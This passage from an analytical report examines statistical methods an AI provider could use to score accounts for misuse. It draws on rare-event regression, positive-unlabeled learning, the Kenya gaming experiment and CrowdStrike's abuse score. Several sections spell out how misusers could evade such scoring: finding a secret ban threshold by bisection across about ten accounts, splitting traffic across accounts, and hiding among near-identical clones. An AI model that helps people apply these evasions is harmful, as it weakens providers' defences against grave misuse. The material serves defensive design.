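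$$\ln\left[\left(\frac{1-\tau}{\tau}\right)\left(\frac{\bar{y}}{1-\bar{y}}\right)\right]$$

where $\tau$ is the share of positives in the population and $\bar{y}$ their share in the sample. Suppose a provider compares 100 misusers with 500 other accounts, and one account in 10,000 overall is a misuser's. The correction is about 7.6. An account that the uncorrected model puts at 50% comes out at 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

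The second recommendation deals with a bias. When positives are very rare, ordinary logistic regression makes their probability too low. The model sees the full spread of the negatives but only a few points from the positives, and the least typical positives are probably missing, so it draws the boundary in the wrong place. For a simplified model, King and Zeng put the bias in the constant at roughly

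$$\frac{\bar{\pi}-0.5}{n\bar{\pi}(1-\bar{\pi})}$$

with $n$ cases and an average probability of $\bar{\pi}$. For very rare events, this is about minus one divided by twice the number of positives. With five misusers it is about −0.1, which makes the estimated probabilities some 10% too low.

That is worth fixing, but the remaining uncertainty is much larger. A count of five cases shows only that the expected number was probably between 1.6 and 11.7. And with thousands of indicators and five misusers, some indicator will almost certainly separate the five from everyone else in the sample by coincidence, and ordinary logistic regression then has no finite estimate. In *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, Allison argues for always using a variant called penalised likelihood, which does give a finite estimate in such cases but doesn't show whether the separation is a coincidence.

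King and Zeng's method also requires that the positive cases in the data be all the positives or a random sample of them. King and Zeng give the example of a researcher who compares liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of Americans who don't have the disease. Besides having liver cancer, the patients differ from the sample in having sought care, found the right specialist and taken the right tests, so the regression would mix up the causes of cancer with the causes of being diagnosed.

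Confirmed misusers are like those patients. They are the people whose requests tripped a filter, whose victims complained or who were careless about payment. If a regression compares this unrepresentative group with ordinary customers, its weights will partly reflect what gets people caught, which distorts the ranking of accounts. The provider also doesn't know $\tau$, but that is less damaging, because a wrong $\tau$ shifts every account's estimated probability without changing the ranking.

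King and Zeng suggest drawing the comparison group from people who took the same test and turned out to be healthy. For a provider, these would be accounts it investigated for the same reasons and cleared. The resulting score would be valid only for accounts that had already attracted suspicion.

### Learning when most misusers have no label

The other method treats the status of unexamined accounts as unknown. In *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Elkan and Noto (2008) wanted to find proteins that belonged in a specialised database but were missing from it. They had a list of proteins that belonged and a much larger collection in which only a minority did.

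Let $x$ be an account's record, $y=1$ if the account is a misuser's, and $s=1$ if the provider has confirmed it. The provider trains an ordinary model to tell confirmed accounts from all the others, which estimates $p(s=1 \mid x)$. Elkan and Noto then assume that every misuser has the same chance $c$ of being confirmed, whatever the record looks like. It follows that

$$p(y=1 \mid x) = \frac{p(s=1 \mid x)}{c}$$

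If the provider confirms one misuser in five, it multiplies every probability by five. It doesn't need $c$ to rank the accounts, because dividing by a constant doesn't change their order.

This result holds only if the provider catches the same share of misusers among all kinds of accounts. Suppose that one in 1,000 careless-looking accounts belongs to a misuser, and the provider catches half of these misusers. Among careful-looking accounts, one in 100 belongs to a misuser, but the provider catches only 1% of them. The model will learn a probability of 0.05% for careless-looking accounts and 0.01% for careful-looking ones. It will therefore score the careless-looking accounts five times as high, although the careful-looking ones are ten times as likely to belong to misusers.

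Elkan and Noto estimate $c$ by averaging the model's output over confirmed cases kept out of training. In an artificial test with 20 such cases, they got 0.193 when the truth was 0.2. But their derivation also assumes that any record belonging to a confirmed case could only have come from a positive. That assumption is badly wrong if a chemistry student and a poisoner leave the same billing record. Suppose half of all misusers are confirmed, and only one in 100 accounts with a certain kind of record belongs to a misuser. If all the confirmed cases have that kind of record, the model's output for them will be 0.5%, and so will the estimate of $c$. Dividing the output by the estimate gives a 100% probability of misuse for every account of that kind, including the 99% that are innocent.

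Later researchers have examined the assumption that every positive has the same chance, $c$, of being labeled. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data by Identifying the Annotation Process* warns that real problems can violate it badly, and Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, note that confirmed cases are often the more obvious ones. The survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) replaces $c$ with a propensity score, $e(x)$, the chance that a positive with record $x$ gets a label. An analyst who knows $e(x)$ can correct for the bias, but otherwise further assumptions are needed. Bekker and colleagues found that allowing for the bias improved their classifiers even when $e(x)$ was unknown.

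A provider knows part of its own $e(x)$ because it knows which flags lead to an investigation. If it never investigates unflagged accounts, their $e(x)$ is zero, and reweighting cannot account for misusers who never appear in the data. Investigating accounts at random would supply the missing data, but it would take the thousands of hours calculated earlier.

### The argument from terrorism

The best-known case against this kind of prediction is *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (Jonas and Harper, 2006). In the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, US agencies considered searching commercial and government records for terrorists, and Jonas and Harper argued that this would fail. Jonas was an IBM engineer, and Harper worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

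Jonas and Harper did not object to data mining in business. A retailer can learn about its customers from millions of purchases, and models of card fraud learn from many thousands of known cases a year. Major terrorist incidents happen only once or twice every few years, and each is planned and carried out differently. Jonas and Harper concluded that there is no pattern to learn, and that searching without one would overwhelm investigators with innocent suspects, for the base-rate reasons that apply to any rare offence.

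They also rejected anomaly detection as a fallback, because everyone is unusual in some way and terrorists could evade the search by behaving as normally as possible. The search might then do worse than picking people at random.

Their main example is a list that Hank Asher, the owner of a data company called Seisint, made in the days after the attacks. He searched for people with characteristics he thought might suggest terrorist ties, including ethnicity and religion, and found 1,200. Five were hijackers. That rate, one in 240, is tens of thousands of times higher than picking Americans at random would give, and a team could investigate 1,200 people. But Asher already knew who had attacked and how, so he was in effect testing his score on the cases that inspired it. The five hits are therefore almost no evidence of whether the list would have found the next group.

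Jonas and Harper preferred to start from known suspects and follow their connections. US authorities already suspected two of the hijackers, and the group shared addresses, phone numbers and credit cards. One hijacker had booked his ticket with another's frequent-flyer number.

### Replies to Jonas and Harper

Taipale answered them a month later at a Senate hearing, in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs* (2007). He argued that although attacks are rare, the steps that lead up to them, such as identity theft, money transfers and front businesses, happen often enough to train a model. He said a system can combine several such models to look for the rare attack.

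An AI provider could do this with stolen cards, fake identities and attempts to get around bans, which all supply plenty of labels. The gain depends on what share of grave misusers take those steps. Suppose that 1% of ordinary accounts use a fake identity and one account in 10,000 belongs to a grave misuser. If half of the grave misusers use a fake identity, about one in 200 of the accounts with fake identities belongs to a grave misuser. If only 2% of them do, it's one in 5,000. The provider needs confirmed grave cases to estimate that share, and it has few of them.

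Taipale also objected that the arithmetic of false alarms assumes a single test. Real systems screen in stages, with a cheap, broad test first and a more accurate one for the accounts it flags. In the earlier example of a million accounts, the score flagged 90 misusers and 9,999 innocent accounts. If a second test catches 90% of those misusers and wrongly flags 1% of those innocent accounts, it leaves 81 misusers and about 100 innocent accounts, so nearly half of the final flags are right. This works only if the second test uses new evidence, such as the text of the requests, because a second score built on the same telemetry would tend to be wrong about the same honest customers. Taipale cites early research in which staged screening missed almost nobody, but adds that the method still needed testing in real systems.

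He thought that trying to evade a check could give people away. British forces in Northern Ireland would set up a roadblock on a main road and watch the side roads for drivers who turned off. This method works only if the evasion is recognisable, and it isn't when a misuser simply sends fewer requests.

The two sides were closer than they sounded on how to use the results. Taipale wanted data mining only to guide investigations, never as proof of guilt. He also quoted Jonas as writing that it could be "quite useful" for deciding which of many existing suspects to pursue first. Neither side had much evidence of how well data mining worked. When senators asked whether it had stopped any attacks, Harper (2007) replied that secrecy made it hard to tell which programs used it, let alone whether they worked.

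One part of the 2006 argument is now weaker. Jonas and Harper thought that fraud models needed many thousands of examples, but Ant's pretrained model got useful results from 76, plus several hundred more used to choose its settings. Those 76 cases were all payment fraud and probably had much in common. Twenty confirmed cases of grave AI misuse might include a poisoning, several unrelated cyberattacks and two attempts at a weapon, with only a few examples of each kind.

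The argument covers only one of the three kinds of misuse, rare and grave harm. Fraud against the provider is the kind of problem for which Jonas and Harper accepted that data mining works. High-volume breaches of the terms, such as illicit distillation, produce plenty of cases, even if the labels are biased towards breaches that are easy to catch.

Even for grave harm, an AI provider has one advantage over the counterterrorism agencies of 2006. The hijackers' preparations were scattered across banks, landlords and airlines. Someone who wants a model's help with a weapon has to ask the model for it, so the provider can train a classifier to recognise such requests, using examples written by its own experts. A score built from usage records keeps this advantage only if it includes the classifier's flags.

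## When borrowers know the scoring rule: the Kenya experiment

Borrowers who know about a score have a reason to change their habits, which the South American subscribers lacked because they made their calls before anyone used calls to score them. In Kenya, the finance research group CGAP estimated in 2018 that 27% of adults had an outstanding loan from a digital lender. People there have learned which habits raise their credit limits. Bloomberg reported in 2015 on a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study one lender's approvals for several months, then took $30,000 in a single day.

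Björkegren, who co-wrote the South American study, worked with Blumenstock and Knight to measure how much this kind of gaming damages a score and to design a scoring rule that accounts for it. They first described their experiment in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) and revised the analysis in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), which the *American Economic Review* lists as forthcoming.

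### Paying people to change their habits

Financial regulations kept the researchers from making real loans, so they paid people for using their phones like a certain type of person. They worked with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, to put an app on the phones of 1,557 adults. The app recorded calls, texts, app use, battery levels and location, and produced more than 1,000 indicators. An initial survey supplied labels, such as each person's income and whether they scored above the median on a reasoning test.

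Each week the app gave every participant a "challenge". In control weeks the payment didn't depend on behaviour, so the app recorded what people did naturally. In other weeks it paid people for one behaviour, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The researchers chose the behaviour and the rate at random, then compared those weeks with control weeks to see how much the incentive changed what people did.

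A reward of one cent per text would lead a typical participant to send an estimated 30 extra texts a week. One cent per outgoing call would lead to about two extra calls, and one cent per incoming call to just under one. Receiving texts was almost as easy to change as sending them, presumably because people asked their friends to write. Participants barely changed the average length of their calls. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change a behaviour as someone at the 10th.

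### How the rule allows for gaming

Suppose a person naturally sends $x$ texts a week, and the rule pays $\beta$ for each one. Sending $x'$ texts instead costs the person $\frac{c}{2}(x'-x)^2$ in money and bother. The first few extra texts are nearly free, and each one after that costs more. The person chooses $x'$ to maximise

$$\beta x' - \frac{c}{2}(x'-x)^2$$

One more text earns $\beta$ and costs about $c(x'-x)$, so the person stops when the two are equal, at

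$$x' = x + \frac{\beta}{c}$$

An ordinary regression chooses the weights that best fit natural behaviour. The manipulation-aware rule uses the weights that best fit the behaviour those weights will cause:

$$\min_{\alpha,\beta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_i\Big[y_i-\alpha-\sum_k\beta_k\Big(x_{ik}+\frac{\beta_k}{c_{ik}}\Big)\Big]^2$$

Here $y_i$ is the amount person $i$ ought to get, $\alpha$ is a constant and $k$ indexes the behaviours. The designer doesn't know each person's costs, so in practice the calculation averages over the estimated distribution of those costs.

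Gaming makes scores less accurate because some people do it more than others. If everyone shifted their behavior by the same amount, gaming would waste their time, but all the scores would rise together and the designer could subtract the rise by adjusting the constant in the scoring rule.

A hypothetical lender looks at two unrelated behaviours, texting and incoming calls, and measures both in standard deviations. A borrower deserves $1 more for each standard deviation above average on either one. Half of the borrowers never game the scoring rule. For the other half, $c$ is 0.5 for texting and 5 for calls.

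An ordinary regression gives each behaviour a weight of 1. A gamer then adds 1/0.5 = 2 units of texting and 1/5 = 0.2 units of calls, and gets $2.20 too much. The lender can subtract the average overpayment of $1.10 from everyone, but each gamer then still gets $1.10 too much and everyone else gets $1.10 too little.

If the weight on texting falls to 0.56, gamers add only 1.12 units of texting and earn 56 cents for each. Texting then brings them 63 cents instead of $2, so nearly halving the weight removes more than two thirds of the gain.

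| Rule | Weight on texting | Weight on calls | Error if nobody games | Error if half do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.00 | 1.00 | $0.00 | $1.10 |
| Texting left out | 0.00 | 0.98 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Ordinary, retrained until it settles | 0.66 | 0.95 | $0.35 | $0.63 |
| Manipulation-aware | 0.56 | 0.93 | $0.45 | $0.60 |

The errors are root mean squared errors, as in the experiment, and the lender resets the constant in each case. Leaving out texting, the obvious precaution, barely improves on the ordinary rule because texting carries half of the information. The manipulation-aware rule keeps some of that information but fits worse when nobody games the rule.

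### Secret and disclosed rules in Nairobi

In the last weeks of the experiment, the challenges paid people up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, for using their phones as a high earner would, for example. The researchers randomly assigned each person an ordinary rule or a manipulation-aware one, and either kept the rule secret or disclosed it. People with a secret rule knew only what the app was predicting, while those with a disclosed rule saw the formula in plain words and could use sliders to work out what different behaviour would earn.

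The ordinary rules came from LASSO, a form of regression that drops weak predictors. For income, the ordinary rule added 0.63 shillings for each outgoing call and 0.07 for each incoming text, and subtracted 0.40 for each text sent. The manipulation-aware rule still added 0.54 for each outgoing call, but subtracted only 0.11 for each text sent. It gave no weight to incoming texts and subtracted 0.12 for each text sent or received in the evening, a behaviour that people found somewhat harder to change.

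Over all the outcomes together, the errors were as follows.

| Rule | Control weeks | Secret | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3.66 | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Manipulation-aware | $3.74 | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23%. Disclosing the manipulation-aware rule instead led to an error 9.3% higher than that of the secret ordinary rule. The 51-cent gap between the two disclosed rules is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). The 7-cent gap between the two secret rules could be due to chance, and so could the 19-cent gap between the disclosed rules for income alone (p = 0.495).

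These figures probably overstate the usual benefit. The 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* explains that the researchers chose outcomes partly because the two rules differed on them, which favours outcomes sensitive to gaming.

The predictions were also weak to begin with. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income, which makes the typical error about 1.5% smaller than it would be if everyone got the same payment. A 2% rise in error is therefore enough to make scoring worse than equal payments. The experiment is good evidence that disclosure encourages gaming and that a designer can limit the damage, but it doesn't show that a disclosed phone score would be worth having.

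### Strategic classification and performative prediction

Choosing a rule with people's reactions in mind is older than the experiment. Computer scientists call it strategic classification, after a 2016 paper by Hardt and co-authors. According to Björkegren and colleagues, that paper examined how gaming can degrade a classifier and showed that finding a nearly optimal classifier is computationally intractable in general. It also gave an efficient method for certain kinds of cost, including the kind in the Kenya model.

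The Kenya app paid a sliding amount, while a classifier gives a yes or a no, and people game the two differently. Suppose a loan is worth $2 to any borrower and each point of score costs $1 to fake. Everyone less than two points below the cut-off will fake their way over it. The lender can raise the cut-off by two points, so that only borrowers who passed the old one can profitably reach the new one. But then the deserving borrowers just above the old cut-off must also fake points or lose the loan.

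Perdomo and co-authors named the broader problem performative prediction in 2020. The term covers any prediction that changes what it predicts, whether or not anyone is trying to cheat. A central question is whether repeated retraining will deal with the change. It does in the two-behaviour example, where the weight on texting goes from 1.00 to 0.45, then 0.80, then 0.57, and settles at 0.66. The final error is slightly higher than that of the manipulation-aware rule because each round of retraining treats the latest behaviour as fixed.

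If texting were a quarter as hard to change, the weight would never settle and would end up alternating between about 0.96 and 0.04. When the weight is low, people stop gaming, so texting becomes informative again and the next round restores the high weight. Björkegren and colleagues found the same alternation in a simulation with three features and parameters that make gaming very damaging. The weights were still alternating after 1,000 rounds of retraining.

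Retraining did much better in simulations that used the costs measured in Kenya. It came close to the manipulation-aware rule after about four rounds, then got somewhat worse. But each round needs new labels, and a provider that confirms five grave cases a quarter couldn't learn much from four rounds.

### API customers and the cost of change

Kenyan participants had to send the extra texts themselves, while an API customer only has to edit some software. A programmer can add a random pause between requests in a few minutes, and doing so takes no more work for ten million requests than for ten. The model assumes that larger changes take more effort, so it describes this kind of gaming badly. Complex patterns, such as the day-to-day variation in someone's texts, were among the hardest things for the Kenyans to change, but they would be among the easiest to change in API traffic. Most of the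 indicators in the South American study measured some sort of variation.

Other changes burden a misuser every time. A new payment card or a verified identity costs money for each account, and sending fewer requests means getting less out of the model. Signals that can only be changed in these ways should get more weight if they also predict misuse. Björkegren and colleagues suggest using market prices to estimate costs where an experiment isn't possible.

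Rough estimates of what it costs people to change their behaviour may be good enough. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, mostly online survey workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to payments for various behaviours. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs, but the researchers calculate that a disclosed income rule built on them would have an error of $3.64, compared with $3.88 for the ordinary rule and $3.59 for one built on measured costs. For the reasoning test, the guesses made no difference. A provider could ask its fraud investigators for similar guesses about misusers. Paying ordinary customers to change their traffic wouldn't provide this information, because misusers have different tools and motives.

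The method also relies on behaviour changing smoothly as the incentive changes. In Kenya, behaviour changed roughly in proportion to the payment, though people seemed less responsive when the app charged them for a behaviour than when it paid them. A provider that suspends accounts above some score creates a cut-off, and a misuser has no reason to lower their score further once they are below it. Most honest customers won't respond at all, since a company is unlikely to rewrite its app to improve a score it doesn't know about.

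That leaves the gaming mostly to the people the provider wants to catch. In the Kenya model, gaming mainly adds noise, because some rich and some poor people are good at it. But suppose misusers send three times as many requests per account as everybody else. If each misuser spreads the work over three accounts, the difference disappears and the indicator is useless, whatever weight the provider gives it. Replacing accounts after a ban makes this even easier.

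The researchers also had a record, from the control weeks, of what people did before the rule existed, when nothing depended on their behaviour. A provider that has kept its logs has a similar record for honest customers, but not for misusers, who have faced filters and bans from the start and may have disguised their traffic from the first request.

The appendix offers a version of the method for rules already in use, in which the designer varies the weights at random and observes how people react. A provider could do this for abuse of free credits if it accepted some extra fraud, but for weapons work it would have to weaken its checks on randomly chosen accounts. Short-lived accounts are less of an obstacle, because Björkegren and colleagues estimated almost the same costs on average when they used only one paid week per person.

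None of this helps when labels are scarce. The labels in the experiment were participants' incomes, which the researchers knew for nearly everyone, and the manipulation-aware rule needs them as much as the ordinary rule does.

### Secrecy as a substitute

The simplest defence is to keep the rule secret, and this worked well in Nairobi. When the ordinary rule was secret, its error was only 12 cents higher than in the control weeks. Participants who had to guess what the app rewarded often guessed wrong. Across the secret challenges, 61% of the estimated changes in behaviour went against what the rule rewarded, though most of these were too small to distinguish from chance. When people could see the rule, 75% of the changes went in the rewarded direction.

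But each challenge lasted only a week, and the participants weren't using 30 SIM cards. Somebody who can open many API accounts can learn the rule by seeing which ones get banned. Suppose a provider bans any new account that sends more than a secret number of requests in a day, somewhere between 1 and 1,000. The misuser sends 500 from one account, then 250 from the next if the first was banned or 750 if it wasn't. By continuing to halve the range, they can find the exact limit with ten accounts.

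The provider can make the scoring rule harder to infer by delaying bans or varying the limit at random, but a delayed ban gives the misuser more time. Björkegren and colleagues note that uncertainty discourages gaming among people who dislike risk. It will do little to discourage someone who risks losing only a cheap account.

A provider that keeps its rule secret should therefore still want one that would work if it leaked. The Kenya model can estimate how much worse a rule would perform if disclosed, without disclosing it. The final version, which the researchers completed after the experiment, estimated that disclosing the manipulation-aware rules would reduce performance by 9.8%, close to the 9.3% they had observed. It was much less accurate for the ordinary rules, predicting an error of $7.78 when the actual error was $4.64, so it is better at identifying rules that would fail if disclosed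 than at predicting how badly they would fail.

Secrecy is also unfair to honest customers, and more so as misusers get better at probing the rule. A misuser with dozens of accounts can work out roughly what counts against an account, while an honest customer with only one can't, and doesn't know what to contest or change after a mistaken suspension. EU law gives people some right to an explanation of automated decisions, but even without it a provider could tell suspended customers which kinds of evidence counted against them without revealing the exact weights. This would disclose little that a persistent misuser couldn't find out anyway.

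## Scoring abuse of a security product with 28 known cases

CrowdStrike sells software that monitors its customers' computers for intruders. An intruder who takes over an administrator's account can use the software's own tools against the customer, and other people experiment on the software to learn how to evade it. CrowdStrike calls both product abuse. This abuse is rare, the people behind it are skilled, and much of what they do looks like an administrator's ordinary work, so CrowdStrike's problem is similar to an AI provider's.

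In September 2026, CrowdStrike's researchers described a score they had built and were already using to find product abuse. They had 28 confirmed cases, too few to estimate an AUC to within ten points, let alone fit a model with thousands of indicators. So they built almost the whole score without labels and used the 28 cases only at the end, to set seven weights.

### Five kinds of record

The score draws on five sources. The first is browser fingerprints, which are combinations of technical details that distinguish one browser from another. The second is a log of sensitive actions, such as creating a new administrator. The others are the network address, a profile of the customer's company, and security tickets from earlier investigations, which may link an account to a known group of attackers.

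The sensitive actions also serve as a first filter. The system produces leads only from activity that includes at least one of these actions, which removes most innocent users before the score can flag them. Taipale recommended this kind of staged screening for counterterrorism.

An AI provider has versions of all five. Classifier flags could replace sensitive actions, and past abuse reports could replace tickets. Browser fingerprints would be less useful because API requests come from customers' servers. People still use a browser to sign up and create keys, though.

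### What is normal for one user

A login from Brazil is unremarkable for a user who lives there and odd for one who has only ever logged in from Norway. CrowdStrike therefore compares activity with what the same user has done before, an approach it adapted from a LinkedIn study of stolen passwords. In that study, Freeman, Jain and colleagues (2016), in *Who Are You?*, scored each login by how much better an attacker would explain it than the account's owner. The part of their formula that concerns a single feature $x$, such as the browser, is

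$$p(\text{attack} \mid x)\,\frac{p(x)}{p(x \mid \text{user})}$$

The first term is the feature's general reputation. The fraction is the feature's share of all logins divided by its share of this user's logins. If a browser accounts for 5% of all logins but half of one user's, the fraction is 0.1, which counts in the user's favour.

If the user has never used that browser before, the denominator is zero and the score is infinite, so the system would treat everyone who buys a new laptop as a thief. Smoothing fixes this by setting aside some probability for things that haven't happened yet. If the system adds one imaginary unseen browser to a user's 99 logins, a new browser has a probability of 1 in 100 and the fraction is 5. For a user with four logins, the probability is 1 in 5 and the fraction is only 0.25. A new browser is therefore much more suspicious for a user with a long, steady history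 than for one who has just joined.

Freeman and colleagues also made the smoothing depend on distance. An unseen address gets the highest probability if it is from the user's usual internet provider, a lower one if it is from an unfamiliar provider in the same country, and the lowest if it is from a new country.

The basic score needs no confirmed takeovers, apart from any that feed into the reputation scores. With six months of history and two features, network address and browser type, it reached an AUC of 0.96, and the most suspicious 10% of logins included 89% of the known takeover attempts. If one login in 10,000 were a takeover, only about one in 1,100 flagged logins would be a takeover. But LinkedIn only needed to decide whom to ask for extra proof of identity, which takes an honest user a minute.

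### Isolation forests

The per-user comparisons produce many separate measures of how unusual a user is, and CrowdStrike combines them with an isolation forest, a standard anomaly detection method. To build a tree, the algorithm takes a small random sample of the data and splits it in two at a random value of a randomly chosen feature. It keeps splitting the pieces the same way until every item is alone or the tree reaches a maximum depth. Unusual items end up alone after fewer splits. If one account sends 10,000 requests an hour and all the others send fewer than 100, about 99% of random splits on that feature will separate it immediately.

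A single tree depends heavily on luck, so the forest averages over many of them. Szalai and Horváth (2026), in *RIFT*, give the usual formula for turning the average number of cuts, $\bar h$, into a score:

$$s = 2^{-\bar h / c(\psi)}, \qquad c(\psi) = 2\sum_{i=1}^{\psi-1}\frac{1}{i} - \frac{2(\psi-1)}{\psi}$$

Here $\psi$ is the sample size and $c(\psi)$ is a typical number of cuts for a sample of that size, about 10.2 for 256 accounts. An account therefore scores 0.5 if it takes 10.2 cuts to isolate, 0.76 if it takes four, and 0.36 if it takes 15.

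A score of 0.76 means only that the account is easy to separate from the rest, not that it has a 76% chance of abuse. The account could belong to a misuser or to a legitimate customer with an unusual use, such as translating Icelandic poetry.

Misusers can also hide their accounts by running many near-identical ones. These form a dense cluster, and the forest needs many cuts to separate one account from the rest. Using small samples reduces this problem. Among a million accounts, a group of 5,000 copies would contribute about one account to each sample of 256, and that account would still stand out. A group of 50,000 would contribute about 13, enough to hide one another.

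Szalai and Horváth describe the isolation forest as still a strong general-purpose baseline. Their alternative scores each item by its distances from the others. It is about as accurate on standard tests, but one version gives steadier scores when the random choices change. That would matter to a customer near a cut-off, whose score could otherwise change just because the provider rebuilt the forest, even if the customer had done nothing new.

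### Ranking the risk factors

The forest can't identify which behaviour is harmful, so CrowdStrike's experts made that judgement. They ranked risk factors as good, bad, very bad or extremely bad, and each source gets its own risk score based on which factors an account triggers.

Each additional factor of the same rank changes the score less than the one before. In a simplified version with invented numbers, every source starts at a score of 0.50. A very bad factor closes 40% of the remaining gap to 1, a bad factor closes 20% of it, and a good factor lowers the score by 20%. One very bad factor then raises the score to 0.70, a second to 0.82 and a third to 0.89.

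The diminishing returns make sense because risk factors overlap. An administrator setting up a new office might create five accounts in an afternoon, and these shouldn't count as five independent pieces of evidence.

### From six scores to one

An account now has six scores between 0 and 1, five from the sources and one from the isolation forest. CrowdStrike multiplies each by a weight, adds them up to get $S$, and rescales the result so that the lowest alert in the batch gets 0 and the highest gets 1:

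$$N = \frac{S - S_{\min}}{S_{\max} - S_{\min}}, \qquad R = \frac{N}{1 + w_0(1 - A)}$$

$R$ is the final score, $A$ is the anomaly score, and $w_0$ is a seventh weight. The division reduces the score of accounts that behave normally. The score stays the same if $A$ is 1, and halves if $A$ is 0 and $w_0$ is 1.

The following account and weights are invented, and the five source scores follow the simplified rule above.

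| Component | What the account did | Score | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | Isolated after about five cuts | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.210 |
| Sensitive actions | Two very bad factors | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.205 |
| Security tickets | One very bad factor | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.105 |
| Network address | One bad factor | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.090 |
| Browser fingerprint | One bad factor | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.060 |
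| Customer profile | One good factor | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.020 |
| Total | | | 1.00 | 0.690 |

If the totals in the batch run from 0.15 to 0.90, $N$ is 0.54/0.75, or 0.72. With $w_0$ at 1, the final score is 0.72/1.30, or about 0.55.

If the same person takes more care to act like other users, and the anomaly score falls to 0.40 while everything else stays the same, the total drops to 0.60. $N$ is also 0.60, so the final score is 0.60/1.60, or about 0.38. Blending in lowers the final score in two ways, because the anomaly score appears in both the sum and the divisor. This is reasonable for a company whose abusers tend to stand out, but for an AI provider worried about a poisoner whose records look like a chemistry student's, it would push the worst cases down the list.

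CrowdStrike set the weights by Bayesian optimisation, a search method suited to problems where each trial takes a lot of time or computing. The program tries some weights, measures the recall, estimates how well untried weights would do, and tries a promising set. CrowdStrike measured recall on repeated random subsets of the data and kept the share of flagged events fixed, because flagging everything would give perfect recall. It then set the cut-off according to how many leads its investigators could handle.

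### The replay and the live trial

The first test replayed three months of records that contained the 28 known cases and compared the score with CrowdStrike's existing detection rules. The second ran the score on live data for five months. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Test | Measure | Score | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Share of known cases found | 39% (24–58%) | 4% (1–18%) |
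| Live trial | Alerts reviewed | 173 | 1,925 |
| Live trial | True cases among them | 23 | 71 |
| Live trial | Precision | 13.3% (9.0–19.2%) | 3.7% (2.9–4.6%) |

The replay percentages mean that the score caught 11 of the 28 cases and the rules caught one. The score also produced 30% fewer leads a month for investigators, but it still missed 17 cases.

The replay result is probably too good, because CrowdStrike tuned the weights on the same data. Suppose someone tried 20 sets of weights, each of which would find 30% of cases in the long run. If luck affected each set independently, the best of the 20 would find about 46% of a sample of 28 on average. Similar weights tend to find the same cases, so the real inflation should be smaller, but nobody can tell how much smaller from the replay alone. CrowdStrike's researchers acknowledge the problem and say they had too few labels to set any aside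 for testing.

A provider that copied the test should also limit the replay to tickets that existed when the activity took place, since a ticket opened during the investigation of a case would give away the answer.

The live trial is better evidence because its data had not been used in the tuning. Investigators had to open between seven and eight of the score's alerts to find one true case, compared with about 27 of the rules' alerts. At half an hour per alert, that is roughly four hours per case instead of 14. The score also raised 57.6% fewer alerts than the rules.

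The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because investigators reviewed a different proportion of each queue and spent only limited time on the new one. It holds if they chose alerts without looking at the scores, but if they opened the most promising ones first, 13.3% overstates the precision of the rest of the new queue. The rules also found three times as many cases in total, so the score could supplement them but not replace them.

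The most valuable result may be the 19 of 23 cases that the high and critical rules had missed. If the 23 were typical, the rules were missing most product abuse before the score existed. The trial couldn't count cases that neither queue flagged, so it is unknown how much abuse both the rules and the score still miss.

Some of the confirmed cases came from staged exercises, in which testers acted as the attacker. *You Are Not My Teammate* (2026), a study of shared accounts in an online team game, shows a weakness of such tests. It compared each player's last five matches with the 20 before them and set a threshold that flagged 15 of 100 accounts. The researchers added ten accounts whose style of play they had deliberately changed, and the detector caught eight. They suggest that the two it missed may have changed less than real cases do. The 80% detection rate therefore depends on how much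 the researchers changed the play, and with only ten accounts, its 95% confidence interval runs from 44% to 97%.

### What experts know that 28 cases can't show

CrowdStrike could in principle have learned from labels which factors indicate abuse, but 28 cases are too few to do this reliably for weak clues. Suppose a clue appears in 30% of abusers and 20% of other users. There is an 11% chance that five or fewer of the 28 abusers would show it, which is less than 20% of them, and the clue would then look like a sign of innocence. Out of 20 such clues, about two would be misread this way.

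An investigator can tell without counting cases that an intruder gains something by creating a new administrator. In a score that adds up clues, knowing whether each clue should raise or lower the score matters more than knowing its exact weight. For example, with five unrelated clues whose best weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, a score that weights them all equally has a correlation of 0.90 with the best possible score. If the clue whose best weight is 3 is given the wrong sign, the correlation falls to 0.54.

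Psychologists noticed the value of crude weights decades ago. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes called models "improper" if nobody had optimised their weights. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016) cites several studies in which models with equal weights performed surprisingly well. *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017) turned these findings into a method, first developed for decisions about releasing defendants before trial. The method selects a few features, fits a regression, and rounds the weights to small whole numbers. It still uses labels to choose the features, whereas CrowdStrike's experts chose theirs from experience.

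Doctors have combined the two sources in another order. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* describes how a panel of experts can write a score by hand and then check it against data, as happened with CHADS₂, a score for predicting strokes. Checking a finished score takes far fewer cases than building one, because the data are needed only to test whether that score works.

Experts can be wrong too, and CrowdStrike designed the system to make their mistakes visible. Each alert lists the factors behind it. One example lists a sensitive action performed three times, a suspicious browser, and a ticket linked to a known group of attackers. For the anomaly score, it lists the ten features that contributed most, based on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a team. During a trial run, these lists helped investigators notice that certain factors kept turning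 up in false alarms, which a score alone would not have shown. The researchers then lowered the rank of some of those factors and removed others.

An AI provider's fraud team could probably write a similar list for stolen cards and bought accounts. For accounts that seek help with weapons, the experts' knowledge would enter the score mostly through classifier flags.

### Stolen accounts and bad customers

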